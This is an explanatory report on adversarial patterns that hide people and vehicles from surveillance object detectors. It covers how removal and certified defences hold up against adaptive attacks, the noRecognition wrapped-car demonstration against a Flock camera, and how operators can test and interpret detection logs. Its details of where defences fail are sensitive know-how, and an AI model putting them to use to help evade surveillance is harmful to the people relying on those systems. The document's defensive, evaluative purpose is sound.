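Zheng and colleagues tested all nine removal defences against adaptive attacks. For SAC, Zmask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they reused the attacks from the papers that introduced those defences, and they designed the others themselves. They publish the results as a chart and conclude that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences. SAC was easy to bypass, and LGS was also vulnerable because an attacker can put more weight on smoothness. NutNet, which performed best in the main test, resisted less well than DIFFender. PAD was largely unaffected, and Zmask and Jedi held up fairly well.

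Why some defences held matters more than the ranking, because the reason indicates whether the next attacker will fail too. PAD resisted because software can't trace corrections back through it, so the researchers had to attack it indirectly, by forcing the pattern to match its surroundings. That obstacle may not last, since attackers of other systems have found ways to approximate a calculation they couldn't trace. DIFFender resisted because its output contains randomness, which makes optimisation harder. An attacker with enough computing power may be able to average over many runs, much as the clothing designers average over lighting and position. DIFFender also had the lowest mean AP of the nine before anyone adapted an attack to it.

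There is better reason to expect Jedi and Zmask to withstand attackers who adapt to them. They look for properties that a strong pattern seems to need, high entropy for Jedi and excessive activity inside the network for Zmask, so an attacker who suppresses the property also weakens the pattern. But the evidence for this comes from patches. In tests by Li and colleagues, Jedi had an AP of 64.4 against an adaptive version of the Leuven patch and 2.3 against AdvTexture, which can spread its effect over the whole outfit.

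Defences can look far better in tests where the attacker doesn't adapt to them. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) combines frequency analysis of the image with adversarial training. Against an AdvTexture pattern whose maker didn't know of the defence, the combination reached an AP of 100.00, and the frequency analysis alone reached 85.94. The paper treats such an attacker as weaker but more realistic, and tests adaptive attacks separately. From the figure of 100 alone, a buyer would learn how the system copes with existing patterns but not with new ones.

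### What the US standards institute concludes

The March 2025 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls attacks on a trained model's input "evasion" and is cautious about every defence against them. Many defences proposed in recent years have failed against stronger attacks. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and another circumvented 13 defences with adaptive attacks. The report also cites a theoretical result that detecting an adversarial input is as hard as classifying it correctly. This is a problem for removal defences, which have to locate the pattern before they can remove it.

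Vassilev and colleagues name adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as three approaches that have proved resilient. The last two provide mathematical guarantees. All three trade accuracy for robustness and require more computing, so they consider it an open problem to build a model that resists evasion and stays accurate. Much of the research they draw on concerns models that classify whole images, but the benchmark shows the same weaknesses in detectors.

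In the report, Vassilev and colleagues also criticise how researchers test defences. Researchers should try to break the defences they propose, but this is difficult and slow, so new defences often look powerful until somebody else attacks them. Vassilev and colleagues still recommend adversarial testing before use, because it can make an attack too difficult or slow for many opponents. They add that high-stakes uses may need further safeguards. NIST (2025) plans to update the report every year.

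### What a buyer may infer from "hardened"

A supplier can call a detector "hardened" whether it retrained the detector on a handful of patches or had outside specialists attack it for months. A buyer therefore has to ask which attacks the system faced and whether the attackers knew how the defence worked.

If the supplier tested only published patterns, the buyer may infer that a person who copies one of them is more likely to be logged. This protection is worth having because real evaders often use simple means. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising anything. But the study also suggests that many evaders would hide behind an umbrella or a parked van, and neither kind of defence described here can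 restore a blocked view.

If the supplier reports adaptive tests, they are much stronger evidence, but only for the detector tested. PBCAT gave an AP of 60.2 against AdvTexture with Faster R-CNN and 16.8 with DN-DETR, so a result on one model doesn't reliably predict the result on another. A major software update is a reason to repeat the tests. A buyer should also ask what share of people wearing the pattern, and what share of people in plain clothes, the system misses at its own operating threshold, because AP doesn't show this. The buyer can check both figures on site with the kind of test described in a later section.

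The choice of method also affects what evidence an investigator has. Removal software produces a mask, and if the system saves it, the log can show that something in a frame looked like an adversarial pattern even when the detector missed the person. Some of these entries will be false alarms caused by ordinary clothing, such as floral dresses, but each identifies a frame worth reviewing. A retrained detector produces no such record when it misses someone. If a supplier can't name the attacks, model version and threshold behind its claim, a buyer should give an empty log from that system no more weight than one from an unprotected detector.

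## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A certified defence has a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. For an object detector, the proof applies to one object in one image. If a car in a test photograph is certified against a single patch covering 1% of the picture, no single patch of that size can stop the detector from reporting the car, whatever the patch's design or position. This holds even if the attacker knows the model, the defence and every setting, because the proof also covers adaptive attacks.

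### How ObjectSeeker works

Removal defences first have to find the patch, and an attacker can design a patch that is hard to find. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, avoid the search. Their software blacks out so many different parts of the image in turn that some of the masks are bound to cover the whole patch:

1. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image at even distances.
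2. For each line, it makes one copy of the image with everything on one side blacked out and another copy with the other side blacked out. The 60 lines give 120 masked copies.
3. An ordinary detector, with no special training, runs on every copy and on the original image.
4. The software drops a box found on a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image. It groups the boxes that remain and replaces each group with one box that covers them all.
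5. It reports the boxes from the original image together with the merged ones.

If there is no patch, the original image yields a good box around each car, and nearly all the boxes from the masked copies drop out as duplicates, so the output hardly changes. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, the AP of the detector YOLOR fell from 94.3 to 92.9. If a patch suppresses the car's box on the original image, the boxes from the masked copies remain, and the car is still logged.

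### One car and one patch

In an invented example, the image is 620 by 620 pixels, so the lines are 20 pixels apart. A car seen from the side covers 28,800 pixels, from 200 to 440 across and 300 to 420 down. The attacker sticks a 62 by 62 pixel patch, exactly 1% of the image, near the front of the car, from 210 to 272 across.

The vertical line at 280 passes just behind the patch. When the software blacks out everything to the left of that line, the copy shows the rear 160 pixels of the car and none of the patch. If the detector finds a car there and draws a box of 160 by 120 pixels (19,200 pixels), it would draw the same box whatever the attacker had printed, because it receives the same pixels.

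The attacker can still influence the original image and every copy in which the patch remains visible, and might use this to create a false "car" box that makes the software drop the good box as a duplicate. But that happens only if the false box contains more than 60% of the good one, which is more than 11,520 pixels of the car. The false box then covers over 40% of the car, so it still counts as a detection. Merging can't undo this, since a merged box is never smaller than the boxes it replaces.

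The general rule is:

L = (τ · |m| − |m \ g|) / |g|

- m is the box found on a masked copy, and g is the true box around the object.
- |m| and |g| are their areas, and |m \ g| is the area of the part of m that lies outside g.
- τ is the 60% limit for dropping duplicates.
- L is a lower bound on the share of the object that some box in the final output will cover.

The box m is safe if L exceeds a chosen minimum, T. In the example, L is 0.6 × 19,200 / 28,800 = 0.4. If the detector's box had run 40 pixels past the rear bumper, L would be (14,400 − 4,800) / 28,800 = 0.33.

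One safe box deals with one patch position. To issue a certificate, the software must find, for every possible position, a masked copy that hides the whole patch and still yields a safe box. A print can't affect a copy in which the patch is hidden, so the software doesn't have to try different prints, and a finite number of checks can cover an unlimited number of attacks.

A patch over the middle of the car is the difficult case. If it runs from 289 to 351 across and from 329 to 391 down, the nearest vertical lines leave only the front or rear third of the car visible. The nearest horizontal lines leave a strip 20 pixels high along the roof or the tyres. In the VOC tests, a box on a masked copy also needed a confidence of at least 0.8. If the detector can't recognise a car that confidently from any of these pieces, the car gets no certificate against patches placed on it, even if every other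 position is safe.

### The limits of the certificate

The certificate guarantees at least one box of the right class that covers more than a share T of the object. Xiang and colleagues set T at 0 for their main results, so a box that touches a corner of a car is enough. They acknowledge that the box could span the whole image, and the log would then record only that there was a car somewhere in it. With T at 0, the guarantee is so loose that in one test the software certified 82.3% of the objects at a setting where the detector found only 80% of them by the usual measure, which requires a well-fitting box.

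A stricter version guarantees a box with an IoU above 0.5, but it works only when the patch is well away from the object. In tests, it certified 48.3% of the objects in VOC and 37.8% in COCO, a harder collection with 80 classes.

The proof doesn't cover false detections. An attacker who can't remove the "car" box may still be able to add a "bus" box to the same vehicle or a "person" box to an empty pavement.

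The check also needs the object's true location and an assumed patch size. Testers have both for labelled photographs, but nobody has them for a street camera's live images. A system in service therefore runs the five steps above and issues no certificates. Certified recall, the share of test objects with a certificate, describes only how the system performed in a test, so an empty log from a street camera comes with no proof that the system missed nothing. Applying the test result to the operator's camera also assumes that its images are like those in the test, which the proof does not establish.

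### The earlier design

*DetectorGuard*, published a year before ObjectSeeker, pairs an ordinary detector with an image classifier built to resist patches. The classifier processes the image in small pieces, so a patch can corrupt only a limited number of them, and estimates whether each location contains an object. If there are strong signs of an object where the detector has drawn no box, the system raises an alert.

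The guarantee is that the system will either report part of the object or raise an alert, but it doesn't cover the object's class. An alert still helps an investigator by marking a frame that someone should look at. However, when Xiang and colleagues ran DetectorGuard with YOLOR on images without patches, it raised false alerts on 5.2% of VOC images and 2.4% of COCO images.

### Certified rates

Xiang and colleagues calculated certified recall for both defences against one square patch covering 1% of the image. They called a patch "far" if the gap between it and the object was more than 10% of the image's height and width, "over" if it overlapped the object's box, and "close" otherwise. KITTI is a collection of road scenes with vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The table gives percentages of all labelled objects, with YOLOR as the detector.

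| Test images | Found without a patch | ObjectSeeker, far | ObjectSeeker, close | ObjectSeeker, over | DetectorGuard, far | DetectorGuard, close | DetectorGuard, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 80 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| COCO | 60 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| KITTI | 80 | 82.3 | 48.9 | 10.3 | 24.2 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

ObjectSeeker's figures include a guarantee of the class. Without it, they would be up to 3.5 points higher.

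The "over" column covers patches that someone wears or sticks on a car. For these, ObjectSeeker certified between 10% and 18% of objects, and the best result with any detector was 22.5%. The guarantee is also weak in those cases. Xiang and colleagues averaged certified recall on VOC over all values of T from 0 to 1 and got 34.5% for far patches but only 4.35% for patches on the object.

These rates understate how well the defence works, for two reasons. First, 47.2% of the objects in COCO and 9.7% of those in VOC cover less than 1% of the image, so the assumed patch could hide them completely and no defence could find them. Larger objects got certificates more often. Second, the proof assumes that the attacker can produce any pixel values, although a real print fades in the sun and blurs with distance. A car without a certificate may therefore still be hard to hide.

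The patch's shape made little difference. Rectangles of the same area, up to 16 times as long as they were wide, gave rates between 16.8% and 21.3% for patches on the object. Enlarging the patch from 1% to 10% of the image barely changed the rates for far and close patches but gradually lowered the rate for patches on the object.

ObjectSeeker needs a lot of computing because the detector has to process 121 images for every frame. With 10 lines in each direction, smaller images and eight graphics cards, it took 40 milliseconds per frame, which is fast enough for live video. Xiang and colleagues also suggest running it on recorded footage. An investigator who suspects that a detector missed something could run ObjectSeeker on the recording and check the frames in which only the masked copies produced a box.

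### A lower score with a proof

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared the two certified defences with the nine removal defences under one, two and three patches. All the patches came from a single attack method, T-SEA. The table shows the AP for detecting people with two detectors and some of the defences.

| Defence | YOLOv3, 1 patch | YOLOv3, 2 | YOLOv3, 3 | Faster R-CNN, 1 patch | Faster R-CNN, 2 | Faster R-CNN, 3 |
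|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 27.1 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 36.5 |
| SAC | 61.9 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 67.4 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 81.3 | 84.7 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| NAPGuard | 87.4 | 85.2 | 83.1 | 85.9 | 84.1 | 81.4 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.6 | 81.4 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 68.3 | no result | 70.6 | 70.0 | no result |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | no result | 71.5 | 71.0 | no result |

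PAD, NAPGuard and NutNet stayed above 80 throughout, while the certified defences reached between 68 and 72. According to the benchmark, part of the problem with extra patches is computing time, which grows exponentially with the number of patches. To cover two patches, ObjectSeeker has to combine its masks in pairs. A set of 40 masks gives up to 1,600 pairs, or up to 64,000 triples for three patches.

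The scores in the table, including those for the certified defences, were measured against one attack. The mathematical guarantee does not cover most of ObjectSeeker's score of 69, because the certified rates for patches on the object were far lower.

The two kinds of defence differ in how far their scores can fall. Suppose that a removal defence finds 87 of 100 people who wear a known pattern, and that a certified defence finds 69, of whom 18 have certificates. If someone designs a new patch to beat each defence, the removal defence's score could drop to any level, and adaptive attacks did get past several such defences. The certified defence's score can't drop below 18 as long as the patch stays within the certificate's limits. An operator who expects people to copy published patterns is better off with the removal defence. If the concern is a capable opponent who will study the system,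 the 18 is better evidence than the 87, though a patch could still hide up to 82 of the 100 people.

The guarantee weakens quickly when there is a second patch. With two patches that each covered 0.5% of the image, Xiang and colleagues certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were on it. They used only 200 photographs and checked one in 2,500 of the possible pairs of patch positions. Checking every pair could only lower these rates.

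### Newer proofs for image classifiers

Much of the recent work certifies image classifiers, which give a whole image one label and don't draw boxes around objects. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) places rectangular masks so that every possible patch position is fully covered by the same number of masks, say six. The classifier labels a copy of the image for each mask. If the labels disagree and one appears exactly six times, the software chooses that label, because the six copies that hide the patch should all get the same label.

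On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, CertMask certified 75.5% of images against a patch covering 2% of the picture. PatchCleanser, an earlier method that applies its masks in pairs and so needs many more runs, certified 62.1%. CertMask assumes a single patch of known size. Lyu and colleagues leave unknown sizes and video to future work, but a surveillance system would have to handle both.

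HiCert, introduced in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025), guarantees a warning instead of a correct label. The software warns if any masked copy of an image gets a different label from the whole image, or the same label with a low confidence score. If an image is certified, any patched version that gets a wrong label triggers the warning. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy was 0.1 points with HiCert, compared with 9.1 points for the best earlier method. The operator sets the confidence threshold, and at the highest setting the software warns about every image.

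*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes the method closest to what an investigator needs. Earlier masking methods for recovering the right label can certify a clean image but never a successfully attacked one, because they require every masked copy to get the same label as the whole image. In an attacked image, the whole image gets the wrong label and the copy that hides the patch gets the right one, so the check fails. MRCert adds further masks to work out whether the image contains a patch, recovers the label from a copy that hides it, and can then certify the result. It did so correctly for 35.1% of ImageNet images with a patch 16 pixels wide.

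A detector version of MRCert could, in principle, certify a frame from the archive, but the method relies on all the masked copies agreeing. Two copies of a street scene normally disagree, because a mask over half the street also hides the cars there. The software would have to match boxes between copies object by object, and decide how much of a car must remain visible before a missing box counts as disagreement. ObjectSeeker's 60% rule does part of this. Certifying that a frame is empty would be harder still, because a patch could cover a small object completely, and comparing masked copies could not recover it.

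Certified classifiers could already help with wrong labels. *DetectorGuard* suggests cutting out the area inside a reported box and having a separate, robust classifier label it again. This could catch a car that a patch has made the detector label as a bus, but it does nothing against a hiding attack, which leaves no box to check.

### Clothes and trucks that exceed the limits

The proofs assume that the patch leaves enough of the object visible. A printed shirt and trousers cover a person from neck to ankles. Any vertical line that excludes all the cloth also excludes the person. A horizontal line at the collar leaves only the head, and one at the ankles leaves only the shoes. ObjectSeeker could certify such a person only if the detector confidently recognised people from their heads alone. A fully painted truck is even less likely to be certified, because no straight line separates the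 windows from the surrounding paint, and a line below the bodywork leaves only a strip of tyre.

A size limit given as a share of the image can hide this problem. A truck that measures 300 by 150 pixels takes up about 2% of a full-HD frame (1,920 by 1,080 pixels). Its paint is therefore no larger than the patches in many certification tests, but it covers nearly the whole truck. A patch's share of the frame also changes with distance. A 40-centimetre patch on a person 1.7 metres tall covers 0.08% of the frame when the person appears 170 pixels high and 1.9% when they appear 850 pixels high. A buyer should therefore ask for the certified rate against patches that cover a given share of the person or vehicle.

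The guarantee also assumes at most one patch per image, so it does not apply when a camera captures two people together who each carry a patch.

When the attacker's pattern covers the whole truck, a better arrangement of masks wouldn't help. These proofs let the attacker put any pixels in the covered area, including a perfect picture of the empty road behind the truck. No detector or human could find the truck then. Real paint can't do this, because its pattern doesn't change with the camera angle and the truck keeps its outline and shadow. A useful certificate for camouflage would have to limit the attacker to colours that a printer can reproduce and to one pattern for all views. Xiang and colleagues leave such physical limits to future work.

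## Testing the system in use against evasion

Benchmarks and certificates describe how a model performed on collections of photographs. An operator needs to know how often the camera over a particular gate misses people or cars that are trying to get past it. The direct test is to send people and cars past that camera and check the log. This may take only a few days, but the result is of little use unless the testers first decide what to count.

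Swearingen's noRecognition project is useful for working through those choices because it has produced both a large set of figures and a public demonstration. At Def Con in August 2026, he drove a Toyota Yaris covered in one of his patterns past a live Flock camera, and he says the system raised no alert.

### What noRecognition has shown

Wilmore reported in *No Recognition* (June 2026) that much of the work still took place in simulation and that Swearingen hoped to try the patterns in front of real cameras soon. Swearingen's software starts with pictures of people in plain clothes, swaps in a pattern, and compares the detector's response to the two versions.

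Assodigitale, an Italian news site, reports the project's caveats about its own figures. The scores are digital, the software simulates both the printing and the camera, and it has full access to the models' weights. The best result was 148 misses in 240 trials (61.7%) against a detector extracted from a real installed camera, and 90% against YOLOv5. The 61.7% is not a result for the car because, according to Hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), it is for garments that cover the whole body, tested on a person detector.

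Press accounts claimed more than these figures support. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) describes garments with patterns that can scramble 11 computer vision models. In the same article, Swearingen says he has beaten every model he tested but is still searching for one pattern that works across many. Someone who walks past an unknown camera in one shirt would need such a pattern, which doesn't exist yet.

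Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) says that the Toyota "passed a demo at fooling surveillance cameras". Centrum.cz's Czech article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* reports one test on one Flock camera and says that no independent audit, raw logs or complete video are available.

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (September 2026) describes a video by Donut Media, the YouTube channel that worked with Swearingen on the Def Con car. Without a wrap, the camera was over 90% confident that the Yaris was a vehicle. With the pattern on the bodywork, it still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. The headline of Carscoops' earlier report, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota*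 (August 2026), had claimed that Flock's cameras couldn't tell the Toyota was a car.

The video may show the same outing as the Def Con demonstration, since Donut Media took part in both. If so, the August reports of complete success left out the attempts in which the camera detected the car. The September article includes no reply from Flock.

Swearingen also has something to sell. By 31 August, his clothing campaign had raised more than $130,000 against an original goal of $5,000, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* He keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators can't train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking how strong they are. Still, the Toyota has at least been in front of a camera in public, whereas nobody has published measurements of how well the stripes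 on Russian trucks work. This evidence shows a Flock customer that a miss is possible, but not how often one would occur.

### Fix the claim and the threshold

Before the test drives, the testers should write down the claim that the log will have to support. If the claim is "No vehicle came through the gate on Tuesday night", the system fails when a vehicle drives through and leaves no vehicle entry of any kind. If the claim is "The blue van did not come through", logging the van as a white car is also a failure, because a search for the van would not return that entry.

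Next, testers need the system's operating threshold. The noRecognition tests used 0.25, but Carscoops reports Swearingen as saying that a Flock camera saves a photo only if it is at least 75% sure that a car is in view. If he is right, a wrap could stop the camera from saving a photo and still count as a failure at the project's threshold. Different models' scores aren't on a common scale, so testers can't convert one result into the other. They should get the threshold from the system's settings or from the supplier in writing, and run the whole test at that value.

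Operators should also check what records remain when their system misses a vehicle. Bitdefender, a security company, wrote that the camera recorded the Toyota correctly while its detection software logged nothing. By Swearingen's account of the 75% rule, a miss would leave no photo. Operators can find out what their own system does by noting any footage, log entry or alert after every test pass.

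The log doesn't show the total number of passes because it leaves out the ones the system missed. To count them all, someone has to stand at the gate with a list, or a second camera has to record continuously.

### Decide how strong the attacker is

A miss rate applies only to the kind of attacker the testers imitated. Four levels cover most needs:

| Attacker | What passes the camera | What a low miss rate supports |
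|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary people and cars | The system works at this site when nobody is trying to evade it |
| Published pattern | Several patterns copied from papers or bought | People who copy or buy such patterns will mostly be in the log |
| Transferred pattern | Patterns made against other, freely available models | So will opponents who can't get hold of this system's model |
| Adaptive white-box attack | Patterns made with full access to this model and its defences | So will a capable specialist, until the model changes |

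The ordinary passes provide the baseline. If the system misses one plain car in ten at dusk, the wrap did not cause all of its misses of the wrapped car at dusk. Testers also need a control that covers the same area without a pattern, because covering a body or a car can lower the score by itself. Hamradio.my reports that noRecognition uses a plain black garment as this control and subtracts the garment's miss rate from the pattern's.

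The 61.7% is the raw share, 148 of 240, and doesn't subtract the people the detector would also have missed in the black garment. If it missed 10% of people in that garment, the pattern would account for about 52 points, but if it missed 40%, the pattern would account for only about 22. Neither Hamradio.my nor Assodigitale gives the black garment's score on that detector, so the pattern's effect is unknown.

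Testing one example of a published pattern isn't enough. Fast Company Middle East reports that each noRecognition garment will have a pattern generated for a single person, so a test with one shirt covers one customer. If there is time for 60 passes, testing ten patterns with six passes each will show more about how the system handles the next pattern than 60 passes with the same one.

Transferred patterns vary even more, as Yan and colleagues showed in their clothing tests. Testers should therefore make patterns against several source models and report each result separately, because an average would hide a pattern that worked.

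An operator usually can't run the white-box level without the supplier, because only the supplier has the model. The level shouldn't be skipped on the assumption that attackers lack the model too. Secrecy is a weak protection, since noRecognition lists a detector taken from a real camera among its targets. A buyer can require the test in the contract. If the supplier refuses, the test report should mark that level as untested.

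### Vary the people, the route and the light

Researchers have often neglected this step. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) reviewed papers that had tried adversarial hats, clothing and eyewear on people, and judged the physical tests too limited to support general claims. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reported that the clothing tests rarely varied the wearers' height and weight or how they wore the clothes. The review recommends testing with people of different heights, weights and body shapes, people with mobility aids, and a range of real surroundings and viewpoints.

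The same advice applies to an operator who plans to test with only two colleagues and a company car. Distances and angles are easier for an operator to test than for a researcher, because the camera is fixed and people reach the gate by only a few routes. The testers can measure where visitors enter and leave the picture, then follow those routes at normal speed.

Testing the four attacker levels in daylight, at dusk and at night, in two directions and at two speeds, would require 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Ten passes for each would make 480 passes, or 16 hours of driving at two minutes a pass. The order of the passes should be random. If all the plain cars went past in the morning and all the wrapped ones in the afternoon, a low sun could produce a difference that looked like the effect of the wrap.

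An evader can choose the hour and the direction, so the worst combination matters more than the average. But with only ten passes for each of the 48 combinations, a few will look poor by chance even if the true rate is the same everywhere. The testers should repeat the two or three worst with more passes before reporting them.

These tests should use the installed camera, at its normal height and with the usual dirt on its lens. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, quotes Flock spokesperson Holly Beilin as saying that nobody should expect the same results from the company's cameras in a sterile indoor laboratory. She wrongly said that IPVM tests plate readers indoors, and Flock corrected that claim. But her general argument is sound, and it applies equally to a supplier's laboratory tests of resistance to evasion.

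### Count passes instead of frames

A miss rate per frame doesn't show whether a visitor will end up in the log. At 61.7% per frame, the chance of missing a person in ten independent frames would be:

0.617¹⁰ ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

If the ten frames always succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 61.7%. Because misses come in runs, the true figure normally lies between that and the chance if the frames were independent.

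In an invented example, half of the passes take place under cloud, where the pattern works in 95% of frames, and half in low sun, where it works in 28.3%. The average over all frames is still 61.7%. Under cloud, the person gets through ten frames unlogged in 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of passes. In low sun, this almost never happens. The miss rate over all passes is about 30%, far from both of the simple calculations. A camera operator who saw only the frame average could not work out this miss rate.

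The rate can even fall below 0.8%. If a shirt hides its wearer from the front in every frame but never from the side, and the path to the door includes a turn, the system will log every visitor. Something similar may have happened with the Toyota when only its bodywork was covered.

The 240 noRecognition trials are simulated captures, so they can't show which of these cases applies to a person walking past a camera. Testers can avoid this problem by counting how many times someone walks past and how many of those passes leave no entry, because this requires no assumption about how frames depend on each other.

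### What a commercial system adds to the model

The parts of a product other than its detector can help or hinder an attacker. Traffic sign recognition, which shows drivers the signs they are approaching, is an example from outside surveillance. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports what it calls the first large-scale measurement of physical attacks on commercial versions of this technology. It found that many of these systems have a feature it names spatial memorisation, which keeps a detected sign in the system until the car has passed the sign's position.

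To hide a sign from a system that remembers the signs it detects, an attack has to work at every moment when a detection could enter memory. Suppose there are ten such moments and a sticker works at each with a probability of 90%. If the moments are independent, the sticker hides the sign for the whole approach in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of cases. A test of the model alone would have given a success rate of 90%.

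Memory should have the opposite effect on false signs, because a single false detection can be enough. A poster that fools the model only 10% of the time would produce a false sign in 65% of approaches (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The paper proposes new measures of success for hiding and appearing attacks that account for this.

A roadside camera that creates one record per vehicle at the first good detection probably behaves similarly. A camera that waits for several detections in a row is easier to evade but harder to trigger falsely. An operator who doesn't know which rule applies can still measure its effect by testing the whole system, from the camera to the log.

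According to Carscoops, Flock's cameras also use details such as a vehicle's wheels and heat signature. If that is correct, a simulation that gives a detector only ordinary colour images leaves out some of the information the camera uses.

Attacks lose different amounts of their digital success when tested in the physical world. Xu and colleagues' T-shirt lost just under a quarter when someone wore it. In an earlier version of the same work, covered in VentureBeat's *Researchers fool person-detecting AI with an adversarial T-shirt*, the loss was about a fifth, from up to 79% to up to 63%. Some of the car camouflage tested on scale models lost far more, especially when the light changed. The 61.7% could therefore fall slightly or almost to zero on real fabric.

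### Put an interval on the result

A small test can give a misleading rate by chance, so the report should state a range as well as the rate. For 148 misses in 240 trials, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 68%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for the difference between simulated and real fabric or any bias from reporting the best of many patterns.

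It also assumes that the trials are independent, which fails when the same few people appear again and again. A common correction is:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

- n is the number of trials.
- m is the number of trials per person.
- ρ is how strongly results for the same person resemble each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (identical).

If the 240 trials came from ten people with 24 trials each, and ρ were 0.2, they would give as much information as about 43 independent trials. The interval would widen to 47–76%. The same correction applies when testers drive one car past a camera many times in one evening.

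The Toyota is at the other extreme. If the public evidence is one drive past one camera without an alert, it rules out very little, because a pattern that worked in only 5% of passes would still produce that result one time in 20.

Operators will more often face the reverse case, in which the system logged every test pass and someone wants to call it reliable. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, depends on the number of passes:

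| Passes, all of them logged | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of passes gives nearly the same answer. A system that makes ten successful detections in a supplier's demonstration could still miss one visitor in four.

A usable entry in a test report might look like this invented example: "Gate camera, software version 7.2, threshold 0.5, dusk, published patterns: 11 of 40 passes missed (28%, interval 16% to 43%). Same car in a plain wrap: 1 of 40 missed (3%, interval 0.4% to 13%)." Someone who later has to interpret an empty log can use those numbers, but could not use a claim like "94% accurate" or "resistant to adversarial patterns".

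### Repeat the test after each update

A test result holds only for the software version tested, and changing the threshold or the lens can affect detection as much as changing the model.

Operators can repeat the test with less work if they keep the footage from the first one. After an update, they run the old recordings through the new version and compare the results pass by pass. For example, across 200 recorded passes, the new version might log 12 that the old one missed but miss three that the old one logged. This comparison is fairer than two separate tests because the people, weather and patterns are identical. The camera must record continuously during the test, because a system that records only when it detects something will have no footage of the passes it missed.

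The patterns in the replayed footage were designed to beat the old version, so a better score may only show that the new version has different weaknesses. Testers who included a white-box attack the first time therefore have to make new patterns against the updated model. The other levels need new passes only occasionally, or when the operator moves or replaces the camera.

The test results should include the dates on which each version was running. An investigator in October who is examining an empty log from a night in March needs the miss rate of the version monitoring the gate that night. If nobody tested that version, the log should be treated as coming from an untested system, even if other versions were tested.

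## How much a detection or a silence is worth

A site test measures how often a camera misses a passing car. An investigator reading last night's log needs to know how likely it is that a car passed, given an entry or the lack of one. Bayes' rule converts the first probability into the second, and it can include the chance of evasion as a separate term.

Suppose a gate camera watches the only road into an industrial estate. An investigator wants to know whether a car drove in between two and three in the morning, and before opening the log she thinks it as likely as not. The other numbers are assumptions too:

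- If an ordinary car drives in, the system logs it 95% of the time.
- If no car drives in, the log still shows one 2% of the time, because of a bush or a reflection.
- If a car with an adversarial pattern drives in, the system misses it 60% of the time.

At a real gate, the miss rates would come from counted passes on site.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are a probability divided by the probability of the opposite, so a 75% chance is the same as odds of 3. Let C be the claim that a car passed and E the evidence in the log. P(E | C) is the probability of E if C is true. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the claim and of its opposite once the evidence is in:

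P(C | E) = P(E | C) · P(C) / P(E)

P(no C | E) = P(E | no C) · P(no C) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one removes P(E):

P(C | E) / P(no C | E) = [P(C) / P(no C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | no C)]

The odds after looking at the log are therefore the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If nobody evades, a report has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, so even odds of 1 become 47.5, which is a probability of 47.5 / 48.5, or 97.9%.

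Evasion enters through the probability of silence when a car did pass:

P(silence | C) = (1 − e) · m + e · a

- e is the share of passing cars that use an evasive pattern.
- m is the miss rate for ordinary cars, 0.05.
- a is the miss rate for cars with a pattern, 0.60.

With e at 30%, the probability of silence when a car passed is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.215. The probability of silence when no car passed is 0.98, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.215 / 0.98 = 0.219. Starting from even odds, the chance that a car passed is then 0.219 / 1.219, or 18%. The probability of a report is 1 − 0.215 = 0.785 when a car passed and 0.02 when none did, so the likelihood ratio of a report is 0.785 / 0.02, or about 39.

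| Share of passing cars that evade | Silence if a car passed | Likelihood ratio of silence | Chance a car passed, after silence | Likelihood ratio of a report | Chance a car passed, after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.051 | 5% | 47.5 | 98% |
| 30% | 0.215 | 0.219 | 18% | 39 | 98% |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.612 | 38% | 20 | 95% |

Silence is strong evidence only because misses are rare, and evasion makes them four or twelve times as common. A report is valuable mainly because false reports are rare, and hiding patterns don't affect that. The patterns only reduce the 95% detection rate on top of the fraction, which falls by little more than half even if every driver evades.

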